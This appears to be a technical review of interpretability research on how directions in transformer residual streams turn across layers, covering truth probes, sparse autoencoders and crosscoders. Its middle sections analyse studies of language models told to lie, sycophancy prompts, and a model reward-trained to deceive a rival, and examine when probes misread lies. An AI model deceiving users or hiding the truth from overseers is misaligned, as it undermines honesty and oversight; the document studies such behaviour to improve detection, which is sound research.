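R² would also be low if the model stretched some directions or rotated different tokens in different ways, so a low value doesn't prove that the model adds the answer from scratch. Oskin tested whether tokens rotate differently by fitting separate rotations for 44 types of token. Even the types that came closest to a clean rotation had an average R² of only 0.20, and the best single case reached 0.50.

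Breaking the answer's logit down by layer gave more direct evidence. The last few MLPs contributed almost all of the logit, with about a third coming from the final one, while attention and the token embedding contributed almost nothing. Every layer changes the residual stream by addition, even when the result is a rotation. Here, the late additions mostly brought in new content along the output directions instead of cancelling old content and rewriting it there.

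### Why the middle layers stay off the output directions

Until the last few layers, the outputs of both attention and the MLPs in these models are nearly perpendicular to the final answer. The angle was between 75° and 96° for attention at every layer, while for the MLPs it stayed near 85° through most of the model and fell to about 55° at the end. Unrelated vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so these angles alone are not evidence that the arrangement has a function.

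Oskin proposes that it protects the prediction. Attention averages vectors called values across positions, and if these vectors lay along the output directions, the averaging would mix those positions' next-word predictions.

To test this, Oskin slightly rotated the values in the trained models towards the output directions and compared the increase in prediction error with the increase from random rotations of the same size. In a second version, each position kept its own rotated value, so attention did not mix positions.

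| Rotation | Damage relative to a random rotation, with mixing | Without mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 64 times | 1.05 times |
| 20° | 84 times | 1.14 times |

The second version is the important control. Turning values towards the output directions is harmful only when attention then mixes them, as the proposal predicts. The ratios somewhat exaggerate the effect because small random rotations do very little harm, which makes the denominator small. At 40°, where random rotations are also harmful, the ratio fell to 16.

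The test shows what happens when someone moves the values in a finished model whose other weights were trained with the values in their original place. It doesn't show why training put the values where it did, and Oskin describes the explanation as an inference from the measurement. The test also doesn't directly explain the behavior of the MLPs, which don't mix positions. Oskin suggests that they write in directions away from the output directions because the content they read and add to is already there.

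A model can work without this arrangement. Oskin also trained models with a penalty that pushed every layer towards the output directions. Six of the 15 runs produced usable models, with an average perplexity of 19.5, close to the 19.2 of the ordinary models (lower is better).

But in these models, the MLPs added an average of 9,103 to the correct answer's logit, and attention subtracted 8,113. In the ordinary models, the MLPs added only 255. The large cancellation fits the idea that mixing along the output directions causes problems, although the models could compensate for them.

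These results come from one small architecture trained on one collection of text. After Oskin aligned two copies of the model by their output directions, the copies' concept directions were still about 90° apart, as unrelated directions would be. The particular concept directions are therefore arbitrary results of training, even if keeping them away from the output directions is useful.

### Putting the results together

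Oskin's shared rotation may explain much of the turning that Henry found. If a direction turned by 29° at every layer, each time in an unrelated plane, its cosine with the starting direction would be multiplied by 0.875 at each layer. It would reach 0.285 after nine or ten layers, a plausible length for Henry's regions in a model with 20 to 30 layers. This comparison is rough because the models and methods differ, but it suggests that a low cosine need not mean that the model did anything specific to that concept.

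A researcher can test this by correcting for the shared rotation. With R fitted on ordinary text between layers i and j, and directions written as row vectors, the corrected cosine is

c_R(i, j) = (u(i)·R)·u(j)

If the similarity comes close to the noise floor for these two layers, the state's direction turned with the rest of the residual stream. If it stays low, the model changed this state in a way that the shared rotation does not explain, for example by adding a second copy. Henry's data would suit this test, with a separate noise floor for each layer.

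The direction in the Sudoku model could also be turning gradually, even though probes transfer stably from layer 4 to layer 7. Three turns of 29° in unrelated planes leave a cosine of 0.67 between the first and last directions, and a probe can easily still work at that angle if the classes are far apart. Distinguishing a gradual turn from a fixed direction would require a cosine matrix, like the one in the preference study, alongside Kniazev and Fijalkow's matrix.

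For reading a state, the transfer score is the most relevant measurement because it tests the probe at the layer where it will be used. A good transfer score is not enough for steering, because a probe can work even when its direction has a cosine of only 0.5 with the state's direction at that layer. A steering vector at that angle has a component of only half its length along the state's direction, and it also pushes activations in other directions. Re-estimating the direction at the layer of the intervention avoids this problem.

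A direction may hardly turn between layers and still have no effect on the output. In Gemma-3-27B, the preference direction was stable from about layer 26 to layer 59, but steering along it changed the model's choices only when applied between layers 17 and 26.

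## When an instruction to lie reverses the direction of truth

The cosines so far compare a state's direction at two layers under one kind of prompt. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) instead compared the directions for a statement's truth at each layer under two kinds of prompt, one with instructions to be honest and one with instructions to lie. Across the layers, the two directions went from parallel to nearly opposite. The paper calls this a rotation, but two directions that never move would produce the same cosines.

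### The two-by-two design

The experiment tests two kinds of statement under each of two system prompts. The model has to say whether a statement such as "Antananarivo is a name of a country" is true or false. The system prompt is either "You are a helpful assistant" or an instruction to lie, such as "Lie on the following question".

| | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Honest prompt | model answers "True" | model answers "False" |
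| Lying prompt | model answers "False" | model answers "True" |

For each prompt and layer, the truth direction is the mean activation at one token position for true statements minus the mean for false ones. Statements count as true or false according to the facts, whatever the model answers. Yang and colleagues then computed the cosine c(l) between the directions for the honest and lying prompts at each layer l.

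They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 156 differently worded lying prompts and a single honest one. The main analysis leaves out trials in which the model did not follow the instruction. A rotation score summarises each curve:

r = largest value of c(i) − c(j), with i in the first half of the layers and j in the second

This score is the highest early cosine minus the lowest late one. It is 0 if the cosine never falls and 2 if the cosine falls from 1 to −1. It leaves out the layers in between, so a sudden flip and a gradual turn can get the same score. Noise also raises the score, because the calculation uses the extreme values. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each score with scores from 10,000 random shuffles of the truth labels.

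### From parallel to nearly opposite

Yang and colleagues found that in the early and middle layers, true and false statements form separate clusters under both the honest and lying prompts, and the two truth directions are roughly parallel. The lying direction then turns away from the honest one, becoming perpendicular to it and finally almost opposite. In Llama, the cosine similarity between the two directions starts to fall at about layer 9. They infer that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms the fact's representation to follow the instruction.

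Earlier, *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) found a similar pattern in Llama-2-70b-chat, where honest and lying probes agreed in the early-middle layers, with a flip around layers 19 to 23. By contrast, the blog post *Iterative Refinement Stages of Lying in LLMs* describes a small Qwen model that never lied when told to, and whose two directions stayed almost parallel through the last layer.

Yang and colleagues ran three further comparisons. In the sycophancy comparison, the user states a wrong opinion and the system prompt tells the model to agree. In the spatial task, Alice and Bob face each other across a table, and the model says whether an object is on the left or right from Bob's side instead of Alice's. The hallucination comparison, a negative control, contrasts questions the model got right in at least eight of ten attempts with questions it got wrong in at least eight of ten.

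| Comparison | Prompts | Mean rotation score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Spatial viewpoint | 20 | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

A cosine cannot exceed 1, so a lying score of 1.447 means the lowest late cosine averaged −0.45 or less. The spatial result is nearly as strong and involves no deception, so the reversal is not specific to lying.

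The paper also counts sycophancy as a case of rotation, but the p-value does not support this, because shuffled labels scored at least as high 63% of the time. The user's opinion is also always wrong in this design. Every false statement therefore comes with the user's claim that it is true, and a classifier could separate the two classes by detecting what the user said.

Hallucination, the negative control, did differ significantly from shuffled labels. Yang and colleagues point out that true and false statements separated poorly in this control and formed curved clusters, which makes a single direction, and therefore the cosine, less meaningful.

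### Single trials and attention heads

The truth directions are averages over many statements. To follow individual trials, Yang and colleagues projected the activations at each layer onto three directions, which separate true from false statements, honest from lying prompts, and successful from failed lies. The trials' paths started close together and diverged at about layer 9, where the cosine also began to fall.

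Failed lies were close to successful lies along the prompt direction but close to honest answers along the success direction. A classifier using all these projections distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy (chance is 33%). On lying prompts it had not seen in training, its accuracy was 77%. Training on explicit lies also transferred in part to role-play, such as a salesperson with an incentive to mislead a customer. A classifier trained this way was 68% accurate on role-play, compared with 82% for one trained on the role-play itself.

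These accuracies show that the activations contain information about the instruction and whether the model follows it, but not what happens to the model's representation of the statement's truth. The paths could diverge at layer 9 just because attention has by then brought information about the instruction to the measured position.

Yang and colleagues also patched attention heads, replacing their activations in the honest run with average activations from the lying run. They used 20 lying prompts with up to 100 examples each. Most heads had little effect, and the most influential ones were in layers 13 to 15. As they patched more of the most influential heads together, up to 30, the answers and the rotation score both moved towards their values in the lying run. Patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect on either.

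The paper states that the patches do not directly establish that rotation causes the behaviour, and suggests that the two have a common cause. One simple possible cause is that late activations contain the answer the model is about to give. If so, any patch that reverses the answer will also reverse the difference between true and false statements.

### Two directions that never move

Suppose that every layer represents truth along a fixed direction u and the answer along another fixed direction v, perpendicular to u. Both have length one. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 if the model is going to answer "True" and −1 if it is going to answer "False". The activation is then

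h = a·t·u + b·s·v + everything else

where a and b are the weights of truth and answer at that layer. Assume that everything else averages out between true and false statements. Under the honest prompt s = t, and under the lying prompt s = −t. Half the difference between the class means is therefore

- honest: a·u + b·v
- lying: a·u − b·v

The dot product of these vectors is a² − b², and both have length √(a² + b²). Their cosine is

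c = (a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

| Truth weight a | Answer weight b | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 37° |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 90° |
| 1 | 3 | −0.8 | 143° |

As the truth weight a falls from 3 to 1 and the answer weight b rises from 1 to 3, the measured directions turn smoothly from nearly parallel to nearly opposite, although u and v stay fixed. The truth component does not have to shrink, because the cosines are the same if a stays at 3 while b grows from 1 to 3 to 9. The late cosine of −0.45 requires an answer weight only about 1.6 times the truth weight.

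Other studies support parts of this picture. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found that linear probes could read the answer a model had been told to give from its intermediate activations, so an answer component is plausible. Negation provides a closer parallel. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, modelled activations for plain and negated statements as

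h ≈ μ + t·g + t·p·q

where μ is the average for the topic and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g points from false to true in both cases, while q reverses under negation. Both can be estimated by ordinary least squares. The equation has the same form as the model for lying, with negation in place of the instruction.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured these two components at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in the lying study. At layer 7, the component that reverses explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and in later layers the general component dominated. If the components are perpendicular, these shares imply that the cosine between the truth directions for plain and negated statements was about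 −0.6 at layer 7, 0 at layer 12, and positive in later layers. *The Geometry of Truth* observed the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, from opposite to perpendicular to aligned, and explained such misalignment by the changing strength of two features.

Treating truth directions as completely fixed is still a simplification. Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes from early layers pointed in different directions, and that only probes from later layers became more alike.

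### The experiment that would tell them apart

The cosine between the honest and lying directions at one layer cannot distinguish a turning direction from two fixed ones. Any two vectors x and y can be written as a sum and a difference:

x = (x + y)/2 + (x − y)/2

y = (x + y)/2 − (x − y)/2

If x is the difference between the model's mean internal states for true and false statements under an honest prompt, and y is the same difference under a lying prompt, then half their sum follows truth under both prompts and half their difference follows the model's answer. These two vectors are perpendicular whenever x and y have the same length, so a study should report lengths as well as cosines. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) reports both for truth vectors with and without added context. The context generally lengthened the vectors, a change that cosines don't measure.

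The decisive test is to train a probe on an early layer, before the answer has formed, and apply it to late layers under both the honest and lying prompts. Suppose the early layer encodes only whether the statement is true, and the honest and lying directions in the late layers have a cosine similarity of −0.8. The table compares fixed directions with a rotation in which only the lying direction turns.

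| Measurement at the late layer | Fixed directions, a = 1 and b = 3 | Lying direction turns |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between honest and lying directions | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Early truth probe under the honest prompt | correct | correct |
| Early truth probe under the lying prompt | correct | reversed |
| Cosine between early and late honest directions | 0.32 | 1 |

If the directions are fixed, the honest direction must also appear to turn, because the answer makes up more and more of it. A cosine taken within each layer cannot show whether the honest condition is stable, though Yang and colleagues treat it as a stable reference.

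The early probe needs the Procrustes correction if the whole residual stream rotates between the layers. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that most steering directions had an absolute cosine of about 0.5 with their counterparts two layers away, and close to chance eight layers away. Yang and colleagues' measure has the advantage of comparing directions within a layer, which cancels any rotation they share.

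Yang and colleagues report only cosines within layers and classifiers trained separately for each prompt, so their results do not settle whether the directions are fixed or really rotate. The failed lies don't settle it either, because we would expect no reversal in either case when the model answers truthfully. The average score was indeed lower for failures (1.030) than for successes (1.448), but only six prompts contributed to it. The missing comparisons could use the same kind of activations that the study recorded.

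A second honest prompt with different wording would be another useful control. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), directions from separate halves of the data had a cosine of 0.9995 when they used the same pair of prompts, but directions from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37. Wording could therefore explain some of the initial drop in the lying study, although it is less likely to explain cosines well below zero.

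### What a late truth probe reads

The closest existing test is in Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). A prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained one probe on ally trials only and another on both kinds, always with the true bit as the label. On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are identical, so a probe that reads the truth and one that reads the answer would fit the training data equally well.

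On rival trials, the probe trained only on ally trials had an area under the ROC curve of 0.006 at the final layer of a Gemma-2-9B model that reward training had taught to deceive the rival every time. This is an almost perfect reversal. The probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. In a Llama-3.1-8B model trained in a similar way, the scores were 0.056 and 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so training on both roles may not explain all of its advantage.

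Given this result, the late layers must have carried something about the true bit besides the answer and the role, so the answer had not simply replaced the truth. The answer and the role together determine the true bit, but a linear probe cannot recover it from those two alone, because the same answer implies opposite true bits for an ally and a rival. Jayabahu's probes were retrained at every layer, however, so their success does not show that the truth direction stayed fixed.

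The angle between the two probes is also consistent with an answer component that grows across layers. In Gemma, their cosine was at least 0.95 up to layer 16 and 0.53 at the final layer. If the ally-only probe reads along a·u + b·v and the other along u, a cosine of 0.53 means the answer weight b is about 1.6 times the truth weight a. This estimate is rough because logistic regression may not recover the directions the model uses.

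Steering produced similar results. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, steering at layer 32 along the ally-only direction moved the share of truthful answers to the rival between 0.161 and 0.929 when the true bit was 1, while steering along the other probe's direction moved it only between 0.365 and 0.524. The other probe detected truth better, but its direction had less influence on the answer, as we would expect if the ally-only direction contained more information about the answer.

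A late probe trained only on honest examples may thus label a lie as true because the model is about to present it as true. A score far below chance is therefore not evidence that the model has lost or hidden the truth. Reversing the probe's sign doesn't help, because the probe would then be wrong on honest answers. Testing it on new honest examples doesn't reveal the problem either. For one of Jayabahu's prompts, two probes were both 100% accurate on ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

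Training and testing the probe on examples where the truth and the answer differ solves this problem, but it requires labelled lies. Without such examples, a probe at an earlier layer may work. In several of Jayabahu's models, the ally-only probe read the stated bit perfectly on rival trials at earlier layers, and its readings reversed only in later ones. But when the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma, then rose to 1.000. In a repeat of that experiment, the ally-only probe scored between 0.374 and 0.551 at every layer tested, so no earlier layer would have given a usable truth probe.

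## Tracing which features persist, split or disappear

Each measurement so far follows one variable that a researcher chose beforehand. To follow many directions at once without choosing them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on each layer and match the features it finds with those at the next layer. A feature with a close match has persisted, one with several partial matches may have split, and one with no match seems to have disappeared. But two autoencoders can find different features even in identical activations, so a missing match is only weak evidence that the model dropped the feature.

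### A dictionary for each layer

As in the truth-probe study, each autoencoder rebuilds the residual stream vector h from a few directions in a large set, its dictionary:

z = σ(E·h + b), ĥ = D·z + c

Each column of D is one feature's direction, usually of length one, and the corresponding entry of z is that feature's activation. The encoder E computes a score for every feature, and σ sets most of the scores to zero.

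Autoencoders differ mainly in their activation function, σ. A ReLU autoencoder zeroes negative scores, and its training penalises large total activation. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest scores. A JumpReLU autoencoder zeroes a feature's score if it falls below a threshold learned for that feature.

Features in a dictionary are numbered arbitrarily, so feature 100 at layer 4 has no particular connection with feature 100 at layer 5. Researchers therefore compare features by their directions or by the tokens that activate them.

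### Matching by direction

The cosine between two decoder directions can be computed without running any text through the model. Suppose a feature at one layer has the direction (1, 0, 0), and the next layer's dictionary contains (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). The cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, so the first entry is the better match. With a threshold of 0.7, a common choice, it is the only match.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, instead looked for the best one-to-one assignment between two whole dictionaries, which can change individual matches. If the earlier layer also has a feature along (0.6, 0.8, 0), its cosine with (0.8, 0.6, 0) is 0.96, and the best overall assignment pairs the two. The original feature is then matched to the entry with a cosine of 0.6. One-to-one matching also cannot represent a split, because each feature gets exactly one partner.

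If the whole residual stream rotates with depth, the cosine similarity between a feature's directions in distant layers falls even when the feature persists. Matching features between neighbouring layers and chaining the matches reduces this problem, but a chain of good matches can still end at a feature with a quite different meaning.

### Matching by activation

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared features by their activations on 10 million tokens. For three of their four measures, they counted a feature as active when its activation reached 20% of its maximum.

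Suppose a general feature for the word "evidence" is active on 400 of 10,000 tokens. A feature at the next layer, for evidence in court, is active on 100 tokens, and both are active on 95. If we treat every activation as 0 or 1, the measures are:

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | share of the later feature's tokens on which the earlier one is active | 95 / 100 | 0.95 |
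| Sufficiency | share of the earlier feature's tokens on which the later one is active | 95 / 400 | 0.24 |
| Jaccard similarity | tokens with both, divided by tokens with at least one | 95 / 405 | 0.23 |
| Pearson correlation | linear relation between the two activations | (0.0095 − 0.04 × 0.01) / √(0.04 × 0.96 × 0.01 × 0.99) | 0.47 |

Specialisation produces high necessity and low sufficiency. Correlation alone would suggest only a moderate relationship, and researchers who required a correlation of 0.95 would count the general feature as having disappeared and the court feature as new.

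When two features each have necessity near 1 for the same later feature, the relationship resembles an AND gate. In one example from Balcells and colleagues, a feature for Estonia almost never fired unless two earlier features did, one for Baltic countries and one mainly for places in Estonia. To call this an AND gate, we would also need to know how often the Estonia feature fires when both earlier features do.

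Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about whether features persist. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained sparse autoencoders on all 18 layers of Geneformer, a transformer that processes gene activity in single cells. Only 2% to 3% of features had a match at the adjacent layer when compared by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. But 97.4% to 99.8% had a link to a feature five or six layers away when measured by co-activation.

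The co-activation criterion was very lenient. A feature met it if just one of about 4,600 candidate partners was active together with it more than eight times as often as chance predicts. An average feature in these dictionaries is active on 0.7% of positions, so such a partner could be inactive on 94% of the positions where the first feature is active. Links this weak show that the layers' contents are related, as expected, but not that any feature persisted.

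### What persisted in GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues used published dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features at the input of each of the model's 12 layers. They counted a feature as passed through if it correlated at 0.95 or higher with some feature at the next layer. By this rule, more than half of the features appeared or vanished at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers.

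They chose the 0.95 threshold by reading pairs of feature descriptions written by GPT-3.5, judging whether each pair meant the same thing, and adjusting the threshold until it separated equivalent pairs from merely similar ones. Some of the descriptions were wrong. For example, one feature labelled as a geographical location responded to the letters "ria". The threshold is therefore a rough judgement, and a lower one would reclassify many vanished features as persistent.

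Some features did persist through many layers. A feature for "panic" continued through six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 at each step. The chain starts in the embedding, before any layer has run, so it probably tracks the word itself rather than something the model computed about fear.

Other chains became more specific. A feature at layer 2 responded to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related feature at layer 4 responded to it only in court cases. A general feature for "special" at layer 5 led to a feature at layer 7 for "Special" in the titles of law enforcement officials. These are selected examples, and the study doesn't estimate how common specialisation is.

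A feature with no match could still be present in the next layer's stream if that layer's dictionary has no entry for it. Balcells and colleagues tested this with the reconstruction error ε = h − ĥ, the part of the stream that the next layer's dictionary does not reconstruct. They took features whose necessity was below 0.4 for every feature at the next layer and projected ε onto each one's direction from the earlier layer. If the feature were still present but missing from the dictionary, this projection should grow with the feature's activation. They found no sign of this and concluded that the features no longer exist downstream, possibly because they split or merged.

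The test rules out less than that. The next layer's dictionary may rebuild the content along the old direction by combining several of its own features, which would put the content in the reconstruction ĥ rather than the error ε. Projecting the whole stream h onto the old direction would include both parts. A better test is to train a new probe at the next layer to predict the old feature's activation, because it would also find the information if its direction had changed. Whether the next layer cancelled the feature is worth asking only if that probe fails.

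### Feature-flow graphs

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) also tried to identify which part of a layer each feature comes from. They used Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, with separate dictionaries for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. For each feature in the residual stream after a layer, they found the highest cosine similarity with any feature in the residual stream before the layer, s(R), the MLP output, s(M), and the attention output, s(A).

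| Match in the previous stream, s(R) | Match in the MLP or attention output, s(M) or s(A) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | the layer passed the feature on |
| high | high | the layer processed an existing feature |
| low | high | the layer created the feature |
| low | low | the cosines do not explain the feature |

Repeating this at every layer gives a flow graph. In one example, Laptev and colleagues trace a particle physics feature at layer 24 back to features for experiments and abstract physics in the first layers. At layer 7, the feature in the graph has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP feature for datasets and measurements, but only 0.30 with its predecessor in the stream, a feature for dark matter. At layer 17, the values are 0.79 and 0.48. They classify both as processed features. The cut-off of 0.5 that they later used for some steering would break the graph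 at both layers, so it is unclear whether this is one feature that changed or three features on related topics.

They checked the matches on real text by recording which predecessors were active together with each feature. The largest group, "From nowhere", had no active predecessor. They suggest sporadic activation or matching errors as explanations. The same feature could fall into different groups on different tokens. A flow graph built from weights alone therefore shows routes that a feature could take, and activations are needed to identify the one it took in a given text.

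The share of features that came only from the previous stream rose after layer 16. In GPT-2 small the trend was the opposite, with more features lacking a match in later layers. Balagansky and colleagues, who also studied Gemma 2, found almost no matches with the same meaning in the early layers, but the share of such matches rose after layer 10. The models differ, and so do the criteria. Requiring a correlation of 0.95 is much stricter than requiring a feature to be the closest available direction and active on the same token.

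### Steering along a flow graph

Laptev and colleagues then steered several layers at once. To suppress scientific topics, they started with ten features, one at layer 3 and nine at layers 18 to 24, and added related features from their flow graphs. The model continued a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics for up to 96 tokens, and GPT-4o mini scored each text's topic and coherence from 0 to 5. Removing features at all layers up to a chosen one gave a better combination of low topic scores and high coherence scores than removing them at one layer. Both methods did better than removing only the original ten features.

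To promote a topic, they started from a single feature at layer 12 and added the directions of matched features at other layers. One of their schedules reduced the strength with depth:

s(l) = s·exp(−0.05·l)

Here the strength at layer 20 is 37% of the strength at layer 0. Steering several layers usually made the topic stronger, but often made the text less coherent. In a smaller test, the ten starting features came from layers 12 to 25, but steering worked best at layer 5. The strengths were not properly tuned in this test, so this result is only suggestive.

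Steering more layers also changes more of the stream, so some of the advantage could come from the size of the change or the number of related features, whether or not the flow graph connects them correctly. To test what the graph adds, an experiment could steer an equal number of features on the same topic, chosen without the graph, with the same total strength at each layer.

A flow graph may also help explain the side effects of steering. An earlier study found that strongly steering a "London" feature at layer 12 produced text about fashion and exhibitions. The flow graph for this feature contained fashion features in the first half of the model. This is one example, found after the side effect was known.

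### One dictionary for several layers

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one set of features for several layers together. It adds up evidence from all of them and uses the resulting activations to rebuild each one:

z = σ(Σ E(l)·h(l) + b), ĥ(l) = D(l)·z + c(l)

A feature has one activation z per token but a separate direction in each layer's D(l), so it can remain the same feature even when its direction changes between layers. Researchers often use the length of its direction in each layer to judge whether the feature is present there.

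Demou, Koromilas and colleagues showed in *fmxcoders* (May 2026) that a feature's direction lengths can be misleading. They trained crosscoders on eight points in the middle layers of four language models and gave each feature two scores. Norm coherence is the sum of the feature's eight direction lengths divided by the largest. Functional coherence replaces each length with the average relative change in the feature's activation when the crosscoder receives zeros instead of that layer's vector. Both scores run from 1, when only one layer contributes, to 8, when all eight contribute equally.

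Suppose a feature has equally long directions at all eight layers. Zeroing one layer changes its activation by 80%, zeroing another by 40%, and zeroing each of four others by 10%. Its norm coherence is 8, but its functional coherence is (0.8 + 0.4 + 4 × 0.1) / 0.8 = 2. In Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7 and average functional coherence was about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that a typical feature depends on one or two layers.

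However, this finding is about the crosscoder's encoder. If a state stays unchanged in the residual stream for eight layers, the encoder needs to read it from only one of them, and training doesn't reward it for reading the others. Low functional coherence therefore shows that a crosscoder's weights are poor evidence of where a feature comes from, but not that the state is absent from the other layers. Probing each layer for the feature's activation would show where the information is readable.

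As a proposed remedy, Demou and colleagues built the encoder and decoder matrices for all layers from a smaller set of shared factors, so a feature's weights at different layers are no longer independent. They also zeroed each layer's input with 5% probability during training, while still requiring the crosscoder to rebuild every layer. A feature that reads only one layer then fails whenever that layer's input is zeroed.

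The table gives the average F1 score, in percent, for detecting classes such as a text's topic or language with the learned features.

| Model | Separate autoencoders | Standard crosscoder | Shared factors | Shared factors and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

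Functional coherence roughly doubled, but only with masking. Shared factors alone left it at about 2 but gave the best classification F1 scores in every model, so the better scores do not come from features that depend on more layers. The rise in coherence is also less impressive because masking trains features to withstand the loss of a layer, which is what functional coherence measures.

There is some evidence that the more coherent features are more meaningful. In Gemma 2 2B, features with functional coherence near 7 responded to words such as US states or verbs of advocacy, while those with coherence of 1.0 responded to digits or closing brackets. GPT-4o mini classified 3,319 of the masked version's features as semantic, compared with 405 of the standard crosscoder's. Demou and colleagues caution that GPT-4o mini's judgments are not always reliable, and they trained each version only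 once per model.

### A split in the model or in the dictionary

In research on sparse autoencoders, "feature splitting" usually refers to a difference between dictionaries at a single layer. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it as a broad feature in a smaller dictionary corresponding to several narrower, almost non-overlapping features in a larger one. Both dictionaries describe the same activations, so the split does not reflect a change inside the model.

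Sparsity can cause a feature to split into narrower ones. If a dictionary can use only one feature for each occurrence of the word "evidence", separate features for legal and scientific evidence describe it more precisely than a general one. If the dictionary can use two, it can combine a general evidence feature with one for the context. In a related problem called absorption, a general feature stops firing on tokens where a more specific one is active. Because of either problem, a state can seem to split between layers when the dictionaries used to read them differ in size or sparsity.

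The effect of sparsity can be large. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into vectors. One feature detected words starting with "a". As the dictionary grew, narrower features took over some of these words and the best feature for the letter became worse, but it improved again in the largest dictionaries. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest ones.

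Despite these splits, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. These results come from the models' output vectors, and intermediate layers may behave differently.

Even with size and sparsity fixed, the random seed changes which features a dictionary learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if it had a match there with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. They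 call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

| Type | Average number of active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |

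Allowing more active features avoided splitting in Peng and colleagues' dictionaries but made features less reproducible here, so no single setting removes both problems.

The 75% match rate is a baseline for matching features across layers. If a quarter of features have no match between two dictionaries for the same layer, then a quarter having no match at the next layer isn't evidence that the model changed them. The baseline must use the same measure and threshold as the comparison between layers. Balcells and colleagues' figures have no such baseline, so we can't tell how many of their vanished features the model actually changed.

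The baseline also varies with depth. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features generally became more reproducible in deeper layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2. This could partly explain why matches became more common with depth in Gemma 2. It would not explain why they became rarer late in GPT-2 small, so that decline is more likely to reflect the model, although Balcells and colleagues used different dictionaries from Gerasimov and colleagues.

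Unstable features are not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different seeds lie in much the same subspace, even when no individual directions match. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tried to rebuild features from one seed as combinations of a few features from another. A single feature was enough for only 20% of them. By that standard, most features "split" between two dictionaries for the same layer of the same model. It is therefore safer to compare the subspaces that groups of features span than to treat each unmatched feature as lost.

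### Controls for a suspected split

Experiments on synthetic data, where the true features are known, confirm that a dictionary alone can cause features to split. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), the data had 256 true features, and 5 of the 20 dictionaries with 512 entries split at least one. None of the study's 200 dictionaries recovered all 256. The true features of a real model aren't known, so researchers have to rely on controls.

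| Control | If the dictionary causes the split | If the model causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a second seed at the earlier layer | the split also appears between the two seeds | the split appears only between layers |
| Vary dictionary size and the number of active features, keeping both equal at the two layers | the split comes and goes | the split remains |
| Estimate the state's direction separately in each context, without a dictionary | the directions are as similar at the later layer as at the earlier one | the directions are similar at the earlier layer and diverge at the later one |

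The last and most direct control uses no dictionary, so dictionary size, sparsity and seed can't affect the result. For "evidence", a researcher would collect pairs of legal sentences that differ in whether they mention evidence, and matching pairs of scientific sentences. The difference of class means gives one direction for each context at each layer. If the model splits the state, the cosine between the two directions should fall from one layer to the next by more than estimation error can explain. The researcher must now choose which variable to test, but can take it from the earlier dictionary results.

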